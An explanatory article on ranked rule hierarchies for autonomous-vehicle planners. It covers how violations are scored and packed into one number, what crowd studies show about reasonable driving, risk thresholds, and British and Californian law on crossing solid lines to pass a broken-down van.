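Discarding the worse of two partial routes to the same node is not safe if a rule measures a maximum, such as the furthest the car strays over the line. Suppose route P reaches a node after straying 0.5 m with a delay of 2 seconds, and route Q reaches it after straying 0.3 m with a delay of 6 seconds. If lane keeping ranks above delay, the search keeps Q and discards P. But if every way onward strays 0.8 m and adds another second, both complete routes have a maximum of 0.8 m and tie on lane keeping. P would then have won, with a delay of 3 seconds against 7.

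A designer could fix this by recording the furthest excursion so far in each node, but every such addition multiplies the size of the network. Halder and colleagues reject graph search for this reason, because their rules score the whole trajectory rather than each link.

### Why no fixed weights reproduce a ranking

A single score would avoid both the long sequence of problems and the network. However, if violations can take any value from zero upwards, no weighted sum with fixed weights reproduces the ranking, even if the weight on the higher rule is very large.

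To see why, take two rules and let the score be *v* times the violation of the higher rule plus *w* times the violation of the lower one. The lowest score wins. Both weights must be positive, since otherwise the score would ignore or reward violations. Now compare two trajectories:

- X keeps the higher rule and breaks the lower one by 1, so it scores *w*.
- Y breaks the higher rule by a small amount *e* and keeps the lower one, so it scores *v* × *e*.

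Lexicographic order puts X first, however small *e* is. The weighted sum puts X first only if *v* × *e* is greater than *w*, so it puts Y first whenever *e* is less than *w*/*v*. If *v* is 1,000 and *w* is 1, an *e* of 0.0005 gives Y a score of 0.5 against 1 for X. Raising *v* to a million corrects the order of that pair, but an *e* of 0.0000005 causes the same error.

No formula, however complicated, can give every pair of violations a score in the correct order. If one did, each possible violation of the higher rule would have a gap between its score with no lower-rule violation and its score with a lower-rule violation of 1. These gaps could not overlap, because a smaller higher-rule violation must always score lower. Each gap would contain at least one fraction (a ratio of whole numbers), so each possible higher-rule violation would have a fraction of its own. That is impossible because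 there are more real numbers than fractions.

The proof assumes that violations of the higher rule can be as small as we like. If two different violations of the higher rule always differ by at least *d*, and the lower rule's violation never exceeds *B*, weights reproduce the ranking whenever *v*/*w* is greater than *B*/*d*. Rules that return only "kept" or "broken" meet this condition. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* uses it by rewarding a trajectory more for keeping one rule than for keeping all the lower rules combined. The planner smooths the jump between "kept" and "broken" so that it can improve a trajectory by small adjustments, but the smoothed rewards match the ranking only approximately.

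A planner's score also only has to rank the right trajectory first, so it can misrank the others. In some problems, weights that achieve this exist even when violations are continuous.

### Packing levels into one number

Halder and colleagues, at two German universities and the car-parts maker ZF, encode the ranking in one score by making the number of possible violations finite. They first write each rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements over time. With operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", a designer can require the car always to stay between the lane boundaries and eventually to make progress. Each formula yields a number that is negative if the car breaks the rule. The planner uses the size of that negative number as the violation, or zero if the car keeps the rule.

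The usual way to calculate this number considers only the worst moment. Two trajectories that stray equally far over the line therefore get the same value, even if one returns to the lane after passing the van and the other stays out. Measuring only time ignores how far the car strays. In a simulated intersection where the car had to make way for an ambulance, a planner that used a time-only measure drove off the road and did not return. Halder and colleagues therefore combine distance and time, with a weight that the designer sets.

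Violations are then sorted into levels. Level 0 means full compliance, and the designer chooses the thresholds for the rest. Speeding by 0.5 km/h and by 1 km/h might fall in the same level, while speeding by 10 km/h would fall in a higher one. Without levels, a planner would choose a trajectory that violates the higher-priority rule by 3.005 and the lower-priority rule by 100 over one that violates them by 3.006 and 2, because only the difference of 0.001 on the higher-priority rule would count.

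Finally, the planner packs the levels into one number. Suppose there are three rules with four levels each, numbered 0 to 3. Each level fits into two binary digits, or bits. The highest-priority rule takes the two bits on the left, the middle rule the next two, and the lowest-priority rule the two on the right. Moving a number two places to the left in binary multiplies it by four, so the rules have weights of 16, 4 and 1.

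| Levels, highest rule first | Binary | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 3 | 00 11 11 | 0 × 16 + 3 × 4 + 3 × 1 = 15 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 01 00 00 | 1 × 16 + 0 × 4 + 0 × 1 = 16 |

The first trajectory breaks both lower rules as badly as the levels allow, but it still beats one that breaks the highest rule by a single level. The lower rules together add at most 15 to the score, one less than the weight on the highest rule. The same holds at every position in the ranking and for any number of rules, provided each rule has enough bits for its highest level. Comparing two scores therefore gives the same result as comparing two lists of levels from the top down.

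The weights become very large as rules are added. In their main test, Halder and colleagues used two yes-or-no rules, which need one bit each, and ten rules with 32 levels, which need five bits each. The total is 52 bits, which gives the top rule a weight of about two quadrillion. Gerdes and Thornton's warning about penalties of very different sizes would apply to a method that follows the slope of the score, but the packed score has no useful slope because it stays flat for small changes in steering and then jumps.

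Halder and colleagues use sampling instead of gradients. Their solver starts with a sequence of steering and acceleration commands and generates 1,000 random variations of it. It simulates each variation, scores the resulting trajectory, and shifts the sequence towards the variations with the lowest scores. It does this 20 times, gradually reducing the number and size of the variations, and returns the best trajectory it has found.

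A finite number of samples cannot guarantee the best trajectory. Halder and colleagues also ran the solver on 10,000 simple problems for which they could calculate the true optimum. Their results imply that the solver missed the optimum in at least 8 per cent of these problems, though its packed score was usually close to the optimal one. A small difference in that score can still reflect a large violation of a low-ranked rule, because low-ranked rules contribute little to it.

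### Errors from coarse levels

Levels discard small differences between trajectories. If two trajectories fall in the same level on a higher-priority rule, a lower-priority rule decides between them, even if one is slightly better on the higher-priority rule. In the example of the broken-down vehicle, one trajectory made more progress than another but broke the lane rule more seriously. Both fell in the same progress level, so the planner preferred the one that kept closer to the lane rule. If the planner had compared their progress exactly, it would have preferred the other trajectory.

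That reversal may be what the designer wants, since the extra progress was slight. In other cases it is clearly an error. In their main test, Halder and colleagues gave the collision rule only two levels, "collision" and "no collision". If a crash were unavoidable, that rule would treat a gentle bump the same as a high-speed impact. Censi and colleagues' graded metrics avoid this problem, and adding levels for impact speed could fix it here.

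Errors on a high-ranked rule also affect the rules below it. Halder and colleagues set up a simple system with eight ranked rules and five levels of violation for each. The exact solution had to break the third rule to protect the second, but the planner broke the second rule more than necessary and kept the third, in effect giving the lower rule priority.

Finer levels reduce these errors. In 10,000 randomly generated versions of the problem, the average unnecessary violation fell as the total number of levels across the eight rules rose from 8 to 160. In the most closely examined example, giving more levels to the higher-priority rules worked better when there were fewer than 40 levels in total, while distributing them evenly worked better from 40 upwards.

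Very fine levels bring back the sensitivity to trivial differences, and coarse levels don't remove it entirely. If a threshold lies at 7, violations of 6.999 and 7.001 fall in different levels, and the difference of 0.002 overrides every lower rule. So the designer has to decide which differences matter for each rule. This is easier than setting weights, because the designer can consider one rule at a time, but Halder and colleagues still had to choose the range of violations for each rule by hand.

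### The test on 1,750 scenarios

Halder and colleagues tested the planner on 1,750 scenes from CommonRoad, a collection of traffic scenarios for comparing planners. They ranked twelve rules, starting with the vehicle's physical limits, followed by collision avoidance and making way for ambulances. Lane keeping was sixth, below the rules on safe distances, and keeping to a schedule was last.

This ranking differs from the one in the broken-down vehicle example, where progress outranked lane keeping. If the planner applied the twelve-rule ranking strictly, it would wait behind the van, because waiting breaks only low-ranked rules. The test is therefore better evidence of how fast the planner resolves conflicts than of how well it gets past obstructions.

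For comparison, they also used the same sampling solver to solve for one rule at a time. This method found no feasible solution in 51.3 per cent of the scenes. In the rest, the two methods' solutions were nearly identical in quality, but solving for one rule at a time took 4.9 seconds on average, against 0.38 seconds for the packed score. That is about 13 times as long, close to what one would expect from solving twelve problems instead of one.

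The failure rate is weaker evidence against the one-at-a-time method in general than it seems. A solution to one stage always satisfies the constraints of the next stage, so a feasible trajectory existed in every scene. The scheme discarded every random sample that did not match the earlier results, and it failed when none was left. A solver that handled the constraints differently, or carried the previous solution forward, might have failed much less often.

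Halder and colleagues ran these tests on a powerful workstation processor, planning 3 seconds ahead in steps of 0.2 seconds. The one-at-a-time scheme took 4.9 seconds, longer than the manoeuvre it was planning. Planning with the packed score took 0.38 seconds, which is far faster but still longer than one step. A simulation can pause while the planner finishes, but a car moving at 50 km/h travels about 5 m in that time.

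The solver did at least as well as each of five other solvers on the same packed score in 74 to 93 per cent of the scenes. The strongest of the five found a better trajectory in about a quarter of the scenes. The planner therefore returns the smallest violation it could find, which may not be the smallest possible.

The planner's most serious limitation is its assumption that every other road user will keep its current velocity. In one simulated intersection, the car was waiting to turn left while another driver stood still nearby. The planner predicted that the driver would stay still, so it planned to cross. The driver then cut in, and the car had to brake hard. It avoided a collision because it replanned every 0.2 seconds.

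Whether a car can safely pass a van on the wrong side of the road depends on how oncoming drivers and pedestrians react. A planner that assumes other road users keep a constant velocity ignores those reactions, so its score measures violations only in the predicted traffic. We can't tell from the test how often a planned breach would be dangerous, or whether other drivers would adapt to it. Halder and colleagues plan to test the method on real roads.

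### Weights that expire

The other way to keep a single score is to measure violations on a continuous scale and look for weights that rank the right trajectory first at a particular moment. In *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) worked out when such weights exist. They work at Torc Robotics, a Daimler Truck subsidiary, and describe their planner as a research prototype.

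The guarantee applies to convex problems, in which any weighted average of two possible solutions is also possible, and its objective value is no higher than the same weighted average of theirs. Driving problems are not always convex. A car may be able to pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but the average of those two paths goes through the obstacle. The planner therefore solves a convex approximation close to its current plan, and the guarantee covers only that approximation.

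One of their examples has two quantities, *x* and *y*, each between 0 and 10. The higher rule requires *x* + *y* to be at most 8, and the lower rule requires *x* to be at most 3. Within those rules, the aim is to make 2*x* + *y* as large as possible. The ranked solution is *x* = 3 and *y* = 5. Now replace the ranking with penalties of *v* for each unit over the first limit and *w* for each unit over the second:

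- Raising *y* by one unit gains 1 and costs *v*.
- Raising *x* by one unit and lowering *y* by one gains 1 and costs *w*.

Neither change improves the solution if both penalties are at least 1, and if both are greater than 1, the ranked solution is the only optimum. The higher rule doesn't need a larger penalty than the lower one, because the two rules don't conflict here. The penalties only have to outweigh the gain from breaking either rule. For convex problems with linear penalties like these, the planner can solve one linear program to check whether a given set of weights works. Hajieghrary and colleagues call the result a certificate.

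Squared penalties are smoother and easier to optimize, but they don't provide this guarantee. Suppose breaking a rule by *e* brings a benefit of *e* and a penalty of *w* × *e*². The benefit is larger than the penalty when *e* is small enough, and the best choice is to break the rule by 1/(2*w*). A larger weight *w* makes the breach smaller but never removes it.

*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes the same group's earlier planner. According to the certificate paper, this planner sorts nine families of driving rules into four tiers and gives higher tiers larger weights. Because it uses squared penalties, it cannot reproduce the ranking exactly when the car would gain something by crossing a limit.

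For the certificate study, the group simulated driving in nuPlan, where the other vehicles react to the car. Their rulebook had 25 rules in safety, legal and comfort tiers, though the planner controlled only 13 of them. They first solved one tier at a time to see what the exact ranking achieves. This planner ranked better than an older one without tiers in 12 of 16 scenes, in most of them because the car overlapped less with other vehicles. Violations at the lowest comfort level rose roughly sevenfold in the median scene, as one would expect when comfort has the lowest priority.

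Engineers commonly set weights far apart, and the group's starting weights had a ratio of 100 to 10 to 1. But in nine of the eleven kinds of scene for which the group could calibrate weights, the central choice from the certificates was close to equal weights, or to 2 to 1 to 1. In two kinds of scene, the comfort weight had to be at least 89, but it started at 10. With that weight, the planner would have sacrificed comfort to follow its target path and speed more closely, even though its tiers were in the right order.

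The right weights change as the car moves. When the group sampled 14 kinds of scene every 2.5 seconds, no single set of weights worked throughout any of them. They then examined one scene, in which the car followed a slow vehicle, every 0.1 seconds. Of the 82 certificates they could check against the next step, only 9 were still valid, and none lasted longer than 0.3 seconds. Certificates expired mainly when the set of rules limiting the car's movement changed, which happened at almost every step.

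To recheck a certificate properly, the planner has to solve the ranked problem again, which the weights were meant to avoid. The group tried a warning that needed less computation, based on whether the pattern of kept and broken tiers had changed. It detected 55 per cent of expired certificates and raised a false alarm for 17 per cent of valid ones. When the warning went off, the planner went back to solving one tier at a time.

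| Method | Median time per step |
|---|---|
| One solve with calibrated weights | 1.14 s |
| Calibrated weights, with the full method after a warning | 6.10 s |
| One tier at a time | 10.85 s |

All three times are well above the 0.1 seconds available for each step. The group had not optimized the software, so their ratios are more informative than the times. The calibrated weights also did not fully reproduce the exact planner's behaviour. With them, 46 per cent of the episodes in which the planner broke a rule at the main legal level matched an episode under the exact method, up from 23 per cent with the starting weights.

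The planner with the warning system nevertheless ranked better than the exact method in nine of eleven scenes, tied in one and lost in one. Hajieghrary and colleagues call this result exploratory because it was one of several comparisons and did not meet the stricter statistical threshold that multiple comparisons require. They suggest that the exact method did worse because, at every step, it finds the smallest violation for the next 3 seconds without considering what position this will leave the car in later. A car can therefore follow the ranking perfectly at each step and still break more important rules over the whole drive.

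## Choosing the order of rules, and where a fixed order fails

So far, the engineers who build a planner have usually chosen how it ranks rules. Censi and colleagues argued that engineers should not choose the most important priorities, those concerning safety and liability. In their view, these belong in national and global regulations developed after an informed public debate. Developers could learn some of the other priorities from data.

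A public debate might settle whether avoiding pedestrians outranks staying in lane, but not the order of every pair of rules. In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) give a formula for the maximum number of possible rulebooks, which is 3⁹¹ (about 2.6 × 10⁴³) for 14 rules. They conclude that developers will need data as well as traffic law to narrow the options.

### What 65 drivers found reasonable

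Most of that team worked at Motional, a self-driving car company, and they collected the data themselves. They simulated several ways of driving through each of 92 traffic scenes, for a total of 576 drives. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks, 65 annotators watched videos of two drives through the same scene and picked the more reasonable one. Each annotator had to have driven more than 20,000 miles in North America and passed a test on easy pairs. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair. The researchers used these answers to score each drive, and took the higher-scoring drive in each pair as the crowd's choice.

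Experts wrote a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing the answers. They ranked avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users first, avoiding collisions with vehicles second, and staying in the drivable area third. Driving on the correct side of the road was in the middle, with obeying the speed limit and staying in lane near the bottom.

The rulebook left 118 pairs unranked, mostly because the experts had not ranked clearance on the left against clearance on the right. In the other pairs, it matched the crowd's choice 78.9 per cent of the time. Helou and colleagues filled the gaps with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions fitted to the annotators' answers, which brought agreement across all pairs to 78.4 per cent. Logistic regression, which in effect adds up weighted violations, reached 79.1 per cent, and a random forest, which takes a vote among many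 decision trees, reached 82.3 per cent. The median annotator agreed with the crowd's choice 84.1 per cent of the time, but this figure is slightly inflated because the annotators' own answers helped to determine that choice.

The strict ranking was about as accurate overall as a weighted sum, but it did better in rare, serious cases. In one pair, the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 of 34 annotators preferred the collision with the vehicle. The rulebook also ranked that collision as the better option, but logistic regression and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better. Only about 14 per cent of the pairs involved any collision, so a model could get such cases wrong and still score well.

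People often disagreed with each other, and the rulebook did worst on those pairs:

| Annotators who chose the more popular drive | Pairs | Rulebook with decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 57.4% correct | 60.9% correct |
| 60–70% | 146 | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 75.4% | 82.7% |
| More than 90% | 763 | 86.8% | 93.3% |

No ranking could do well on the top row, where annotators were nearly evenly split. The errors in the bottom row are harder to excuse, because more than nine in ten annotators agreed on those pairs. The rulebook got about 13 per cent of them wrong, or about 100 pairs, which is roughly a quarter of all its errors.

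Some of these errors came from how the experts measured violations. In one pair, the car either changed lanes to stay further from pedestrians on the pavement or kept to its lane. The rulebook ranked the lane change higher, but all 14 annotators thought it unnecessary, which suggests that the required clearance was too large. In another pair, 33 of 34 annotators preferred a car that passed a pedestrian slowly to one that passed much faster, although the slow car broke the clearance rule by more. Reordering the rules might have produced the answer most annotators preferred in both pairs, but the clearance rules would still have been badly written.

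A third pair of drives does count against strict ranking. One drive came far too close to a vehicle on the right, while the other strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The experts had ranked staying on the correct side above clearance on the right, so the rulebook rated the first drive higher, but none of the 14 annotators preferred it.

The dataset has no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, so it can't be used to learn what people think of a rolling stop. The other vehicles follow fixed paths and don't react to the car. Annotators had to pick the better of two drives, and may have thought neither acceptable. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) reports another user study, in which people had very similar preferences about speed and avoiding collisions but varied widely on how close a car should keep to the lane centre and how far from the road's edge. Crowd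 preferences may therefore be least useful for the rules that determine how a car gets past a van.

### Seven groups of rules

*ScenicRules*, released in February 2026, has 19 rules in seven groups. Its baseline order is meant only as a starting point:

| Priority | Group | What its rules do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety-critical | Protect road users directly |
| 2 | Road compliance | Keep the car to the layout of the road |
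| 3 | Safety-enhancing | Make traffic safer and smoother where there is no immediate danger |
| 4 | Social interpretability | Make the car predictable to others |
| 5 | Precautionary measures | Reduce foreseeable risks |
| Lowest | Progress | Gets the car to its destination |
| Lowest | Passenger comfort | Keeps the ride smooth |

A car using this order would wait behind a broken-down van, because crossing to the wrong side breaks a road compliance rule and waiting breaks only the progress rule. But *ScenicRules* lets users reorder the groups to suit the situation. For an ambulance on duty, progress may move above road compliance so that the ambulance can drive against traffic. In dense traffic, where hesitation confuses other drivers, social interpretability moves up. A car with weak brakes should give more priority to precautionary and safety-enhancing rules. *ScenicRules* does not include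 a blocked lane among its examples, although a car stuck behind a van needs the same change as the ambulance.

Users can also fit the order to human judgements. The method starts with the baseline order, tries swapping each pair of groups, and keeps the swap that most improves agreement with people's choices. It repeats this until no swap improves agreement.

The researchers tested their rulebook on the Motional dataset. The baseline order matched the crowd's choice in 80.9 per cent of pairs, and fitting a separate order to each scene raised this to 86.0 per cent. They conclude that people's priorities depend on context, which may be right, but the gain probably overstates how much. They left out progress and comfort, which the dataset did not suit, and fixed safety-critical rules at the top, leaving four groups with only 24 possible orders. They apparently chose the best order for each scene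 using the same answers they scored it on, an average of about 18 pairs per scene. Picking the best of 24 orders this way will raise the score partly by chance, and it can't lower it, because the baseline is one of the 24.

The best evidence that the order should depend on context is a scene in which several pedestrians walk up close to the car. Under the baseline order, the car changes lanes to gain clearance. Most annotators wanted it to hold its course, and the fitted order puts predictability above clearance. The researchers suggest that annotators may have cared about who caused the narrow gap. If so, exempting gaps caused by other people from the clearance rule might fix the problem without changing the order, much as splitting collisions by fault does in Censi and colleagues' example.

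A rule's definition can matter as much as its rank. In the standard version, a car breaks the correct-side rule if any part of it is over the line. When the researchers counted only the car's centre point, the rulebook ranked 69 pairs differently and its accuracy fell by two points. A regulator who fixed the order of the rules but let manufacturers define them would therefore leave part of the decision to the manufacturers.

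*ScenicRules* also reports tests of two planners, one that steers along a given path using hand-written control rules and one that learned to drive by trial and error in a simulator. The researchers ran both through 200 ordinary scenes and 27 near-accidents based on collision reports filed in California. For each scene, a search program tried 30 combinations of details such as speeds and distances to find ones that would make the planner break a rule. The average error in the table is 0 if the planner keeps every rule and 1 if it breaks them all, and breaking a higher-ranked rule adds more to it.

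| Scenes | Hand-written planner: runs with a violation | Average error | Learned planner: runs with a violation | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, vehicles only | 76.6% | 0.127 | 96.9% | 0.134 |
| Ordinary, with vulnerable road users | 86.4% | 0.124 | 97.7% | 0.161 |
| Near-accident, vehicles only | 99.3% | 0.470 | 96.5% | 0.252 |
| Near-accident, with vulnerable road users | 98.0% | 0.265 | 92.7% | 0.105 |

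The learned planner did somewhat worse in ordinary scenes and much better in near-accidents. The violation rates look alarming because the search was designed to find failures and breaking any one rule counts as a violation. Neither planner chose its trajectories by this ranking, so the results don't show whether a car that did would drive better.

Wongpiromsarn co-wrote the original rulebook work, the Motional study and *ScenicRules*. Much of the evidence that rulebooks match human judgement comes from people who helped to develop them, though that doesn't make the findings wrong.

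### Gains too small to matter

The near miss that all 14 annotators rejected shows the problem with letting a small difference on a high rule override a large difference on a lower one. Suppose a car should leave 1 m when it passes the van, and this rule ranks above avoiding delay. The road is narrow, and the car can either pass at once with a gap of 89 cm or wait 40 seconds for an oncoming bus to clear and pass with 90 cm. Waiting ranks higher because the car then falls 10 cm short of the required gap instead of 11. It would still rank higher if the bus took 40 minutes. Few people would want to wait behind a van for one extra centimetre, which the car may not be able to measure reliably.

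The obvious remedy is to treat nearly equal values as tied. Suppose the planner ignores any difference in clearance of 5 cm or less and then compares delay. It has three trajectories to choose from:

| Trajectory | Short of the required gap by | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 cm | 20 s |
| Q | 4 cm | 10 s |
| R | 8 cm | None |

P and Q differ by only 4 cm, so they tie on clearance, and Q wins because it is quicker. Q and R also differ by 4 cm, so R wins for the same reason. But P and R differ by 8 cm, which is more than the tolerance, so P wins on clearance. Q therefore beats P, R beats Q and P beats R, which is the kind of circular preference that rulebooks were supposed to rule out.

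This can make a car's behaviour depend on the order in which its planner generates the options. Many programs look for the best option by comparing two trajectories, keeping the winner and comparing it with the next. Such a program ends up with R if it starts with P and Q, with P if it starts with Q and R, and with Q if it starts with P and R.

The circular preference disappears if the planner compares each trajectory with a fixed threshold instead of with the other trajectories. If a shortfall of up to 5 cm counts as zero, P and Q both score 0 and R scores 3, so Q is best however the program searches. Wongpiromsarn proved that such thresholds never produce circular preferences. Each trajectory still has one number per rule, so the result is an ordinary rulebook.

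Fixed levels, such as those that Halder and colleagues use, also avoid the circle, apart from the errors that coarse levels introduce. But the width of the levels now decides which trajectory wins:

| Width of each clearance level | Levels of P, Q and R | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | 0, 1, 2 | P |
| 5 cm | 0, 0, 1 | Q |
| 10 cm | 0, 0, 0 | R |

A designer who picks 5 cm levels over 3 cm levels has decided that saving ten seconds is worth coming 4 cm closer to the van. Ranking the rules was meant to avoid such trades. Unlike in a weighted sum, however, the trade has a limit. With 5 cm levels, no amount of time saved makes R better than Q.

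Helou and colleagues suggest learning such thresholds from data, so that the planner could ignore a small breach of a high rule. That would have helped with the near miss. But an annotator who accepts a small excursion over the centre line has also seen what the car gained by it, and might have rejected the same excursion if it had gained nothing. A threshold fitted to these answers therefore averages many different trade-offs, although it appears to describe a single rule.

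### A risk that is never zero

Uncertainty causes a more serious problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that driving always carries some chance of killing someone, so a strict reading of "do not kill" might forbid a machine from driving at all.

Suppose the top rule measures the chance of a collision. For the car behind the van, the planner estimates this chance at 2 in 100 million if the car waits, since someone could run into the back of it, and 3 in 100 million if it passes. The planner therefore chooses to wait. A fraction of a second later it repeats the comparison with similar numbers, and the car keeps waiting. Progress ranks below collision avoidance, so it would count only if the two risks were exactly equal, which estimated probabilities almost never are. The lower rules therefore have almost no effect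 on what the car does.

Halder and colleagues avoid this by assuming that other road users keep their current velocity. Each trajectory then either causes a collision or doesn't, so many of them tie at zero. However, the planner doesn't account for the risk that its prediction is wrong.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, keeps the risk in the calculation and treats options as tied if they meet a threshold, the same kind used in her earlier rulebooks. If no option meets the threshold, the planner minimizes the risk before moving on to the next rule. With a threshold of 1 in 10 million, waiting and passing are both acceptable, so the planner can choose based on progress, and the car passes the van.

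The choice of risk measure can also determine whether a maneuver passes a rule. Suppose a car merging onto a highway makes the driver behind brake in only 5 cases out of 100, at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 m/s². The average over all 100 cases is 0.3 m/s², and the worst case is 10. The average of the worst 5 per cent, known as conditional value at risk, is 6. With a threshold of 1 m/s², the merge passes on the overall average but fails on the other two measures. Wongpiromsarn used conditional value at risk in a simulated highway merge, with rules on collisions, rear braking, headway and comfort.

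Her algorithm divides the possible ways of driving into regions, estimates the risk at the centre of each, and works out how far the risk could differ elsewhere in the region, so it doesn't need a formula for the risk. For example, a region might cover target speeds from 8 to 12 m/s, with a risk of 0.02 at 10 m/s. If the risk can change by at most 0.005 for each 1 m/s, it must lie between 0.01 and 0.03 throughout the region. Every speed in the region is then acceptable if the threshold is 0.04, but none is if the threshold is 0.005. In the second case, the algorithm can discard the region once it finds a less risky speed elsewhere. It splits the remaining regions into smaller ones until it runs out of time, then returns a choice and a limit on how far that choice could be from the best.

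That limit holds only if the designer knows how fast the risk can change and can calculate the risk at each centre. Calculating the risk is difficult when collisions are rare. If the threshold is 1 in 10 million, a planner that estimates risk by simulation would need an average of ten million runs to produce one collision at that threshold.

A threshold lets the car move, but someone has to decide how much danger is acceptable in exchange for progress. Even at a threshold of one collision in 10 million manoeuvres, a fleet that made a million such manoeuvres a day, each at the threshold, would have a collision about every ten days. Lowering the threshold tenfold would reduce that to about one every hundred days without changing the order of the rules, but more cars would get stuck.

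Below the threshold, differences in collision risk no longer affect the choice. A trajectory with a collision risk of 9 in 100 million ranks above one with a risk of 1 in 100 million if it saves one second, because both are under the limit. This is the opposite of the centimetre problem, since a trivial gain on a low rule now outweighs a ninefold increase in danger. A designer could add a second collision rule to choose the safer of two otherwise equal trajectories, but it would have to rank below progress for the car to keep moving, so the one-second saving would still decide the choice. Above the threshold, strict priority returns, and a tiny reduction in risk again outweighs everything else.

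### One order for every road

Even with good measurements and no uncertainty, people may want different priorities in different places. Suppose a van has broken down and a tow truck will take 30 minutes to arrive. Further along the road, a taxi has stopped for 20 seconds to let someone out. An automated car could pass either vehicle by driving on the wrong side of the road for 4 seconds. The car will overtake both if progress ranks above lane keeping, and wait for both if lane keeping ranks higher. Many drivers would go round the van and wait for the taxi, but neither order of the two rules can produce that behaviour.

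With a threshold, a fixed order can handle both the taxi and the van. Suppose progress ranks first, but only delay beyond one minute counts as a violation. Waiting for the taxi then scores zero on progress, as overtaking does, so lane keeping decides and the car waits. Waiting for the van would exceed the threshold by 29 minutes, so the car leaves its lane to overtake. Some apparent changes of priority may therefore be differences in the size of a violation. But the threshold is again an implicit trade-off, since it implies that staying in lane is worth a one-minute delay but not a two-minute one.

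In other cases, the order of the rules itself seems to need to change. *Socially-Compatible Behavior Design of Autonomous Vehicles with Verification on Real Human Data* (2020) reports that people's driving preferences vary with right of way, traffic rules and culture. Among drivers already inside a roundabout, who had right of way, the most common style was egoistic (46 per cent). A car that always ranked courtesy above progress would not drive as those drivers did.

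*ScenicRules* describes a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, and treats this as putting comfort above keeping to the correct side. The baseline order would have sent the car through the water. On an empty road, many passengers might prefer the detour, but they would not want comfort to outrank the correct side in general. (The Tesla's software may not have ranked anything, since a video shows only what the car did.)

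If the order of the rules can change, the designer has to specify when. Suppose traffic counts as dense when there are at least eight vehicles within 50 m. The car's priorities then change when the eighth vehicle arrives, perhaps halfway through a manoeuvre that made sense under the old order. Miscounting the vehicles could also make the car apply the wrong priorities, even if the rest of the system works correctly. Requiring traffic to stay dense for a few seconds before the order changes would prevent rapid switching, but the car would be slower to adapt.

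Adding contexts also brings back the long list of programmed exceptions that ranking was supposed to replace. The four movable groups in the fitting experiment allow 24 orders, and a designer with 10 contexts has to pick one for each. Enough contexts could reproduce almost any driving style, including one that crosses the line whenever crossing is convenient. An "ambulance on duty" context is easy to define and check, but defining "traffic too slow for lane keeping to matter" means deciding how much delay justifies crossing a line.

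Censi and colleagues' proposal for publicly set priorities would therefore have to cover thresholds and changes to the order as well as the order itself. Setting every threshold by law would be slow, and the right clearance on a narrow street may be wrong on a wide one. It might work for the law to set the order of the main groups of rules and an upper limit on tolerated risk to people, and for manufacturers to publish the remaining thresholds and the conditions under which their cars change the order.

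## What traffic law allows when the road is blocked or a crash is near

Traffic law has its own priorities and exceptions, so a car that crosses a solid line isn't necessarily breaking the law. The rule about the line may permit crossing in that situation, or a more important rule may override it. If neither applies, a court may still accept that the driver had no reasonable alternative. A manoeuvre that is lawful in one country can be an offence in another.

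### The same van in three countries

Take the broken-down van beside the double line again, with a straight road ahead and nothing coming the other way.

In Britain, rule 129 of the Highway Code, the official guide to the rules of the road, sets conditions on the exceptions mentioned earlier. *Lines and lane markings on the road*, a bulletin for British drivers, reproduces the rule in full. Drivers may cross a solid line on their side to enter a property or side road only if it is safe. They may also cross it "if necessary, provided the road is clear" to pass a stationary vehicle, or a bicycle, horse or road maintenance vehicle moving at 10 mph or less. *Using the road*, also in the Code, bans overtaking across such a line but refers drivers to rule 129 for the exceptions. A British driver can therefore lawfully go around the van under those conditions.

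California is stricter. Section 21460 of its Vehicle Code, as reprinted in Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21460*, forbids driving to the left of double solid yellow lines "except as permitted in this section". In FindLaw's copy, subsection (d) exempts drivers who are turning. *Vehicle Code 21460 VC*, a guide by the law firm Cron, Israels & Stark, lists left turns at intersections, turns out of driveways or private roads, and U-turns as examples. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* also lists entering a carpool lane that has a designated entrance on the left and following instructions at construction works. None of these exceptions covers a broken-down van, so a driver who crosses the lines to go around one appears to break the law, even if the road is clear.

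| Manoeuvre across the solid line, with the road clear | Britain, rule 129 | California, section 21460 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass a broken-down van | Lawful if necessary | No listed exception |
| Overtake a cyclist riding at 8 mph | Lawful if necessary | No listed exception |
| Overtake a cyclist riding at 15 mph | Not allowed | No listed exception |
| Turn into a side road | Lawful if safe | Lawful |

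The words "in this section" make it harder to find an exception elsewhere in the Vehicle Code. The drafters referred to other sections when they wanted to, as in the subsection on double white lines, which also allows whatever section 21655.8 permits. They named no other section for double solid yellow lines. D'Amato and colleagues suggest that an automated car could treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction, but this would be hard to apply to double yellow lines in California, though a court might read the code more generously.

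California also forbids driving so slowly that the car blocks normal traffic, but this is a weak reason to pass the van because the rule exempts drivers who go slowly "in compliance with law". A car that waits behind the van because it may not cross the line has a much stronger claim to this exemption than the Google self-driving car that police once stopped for holding up a queue at 24 mph in a 35 mph zone. Google had capped that car's speed at 25 mph as a precaution, which the law did not require.

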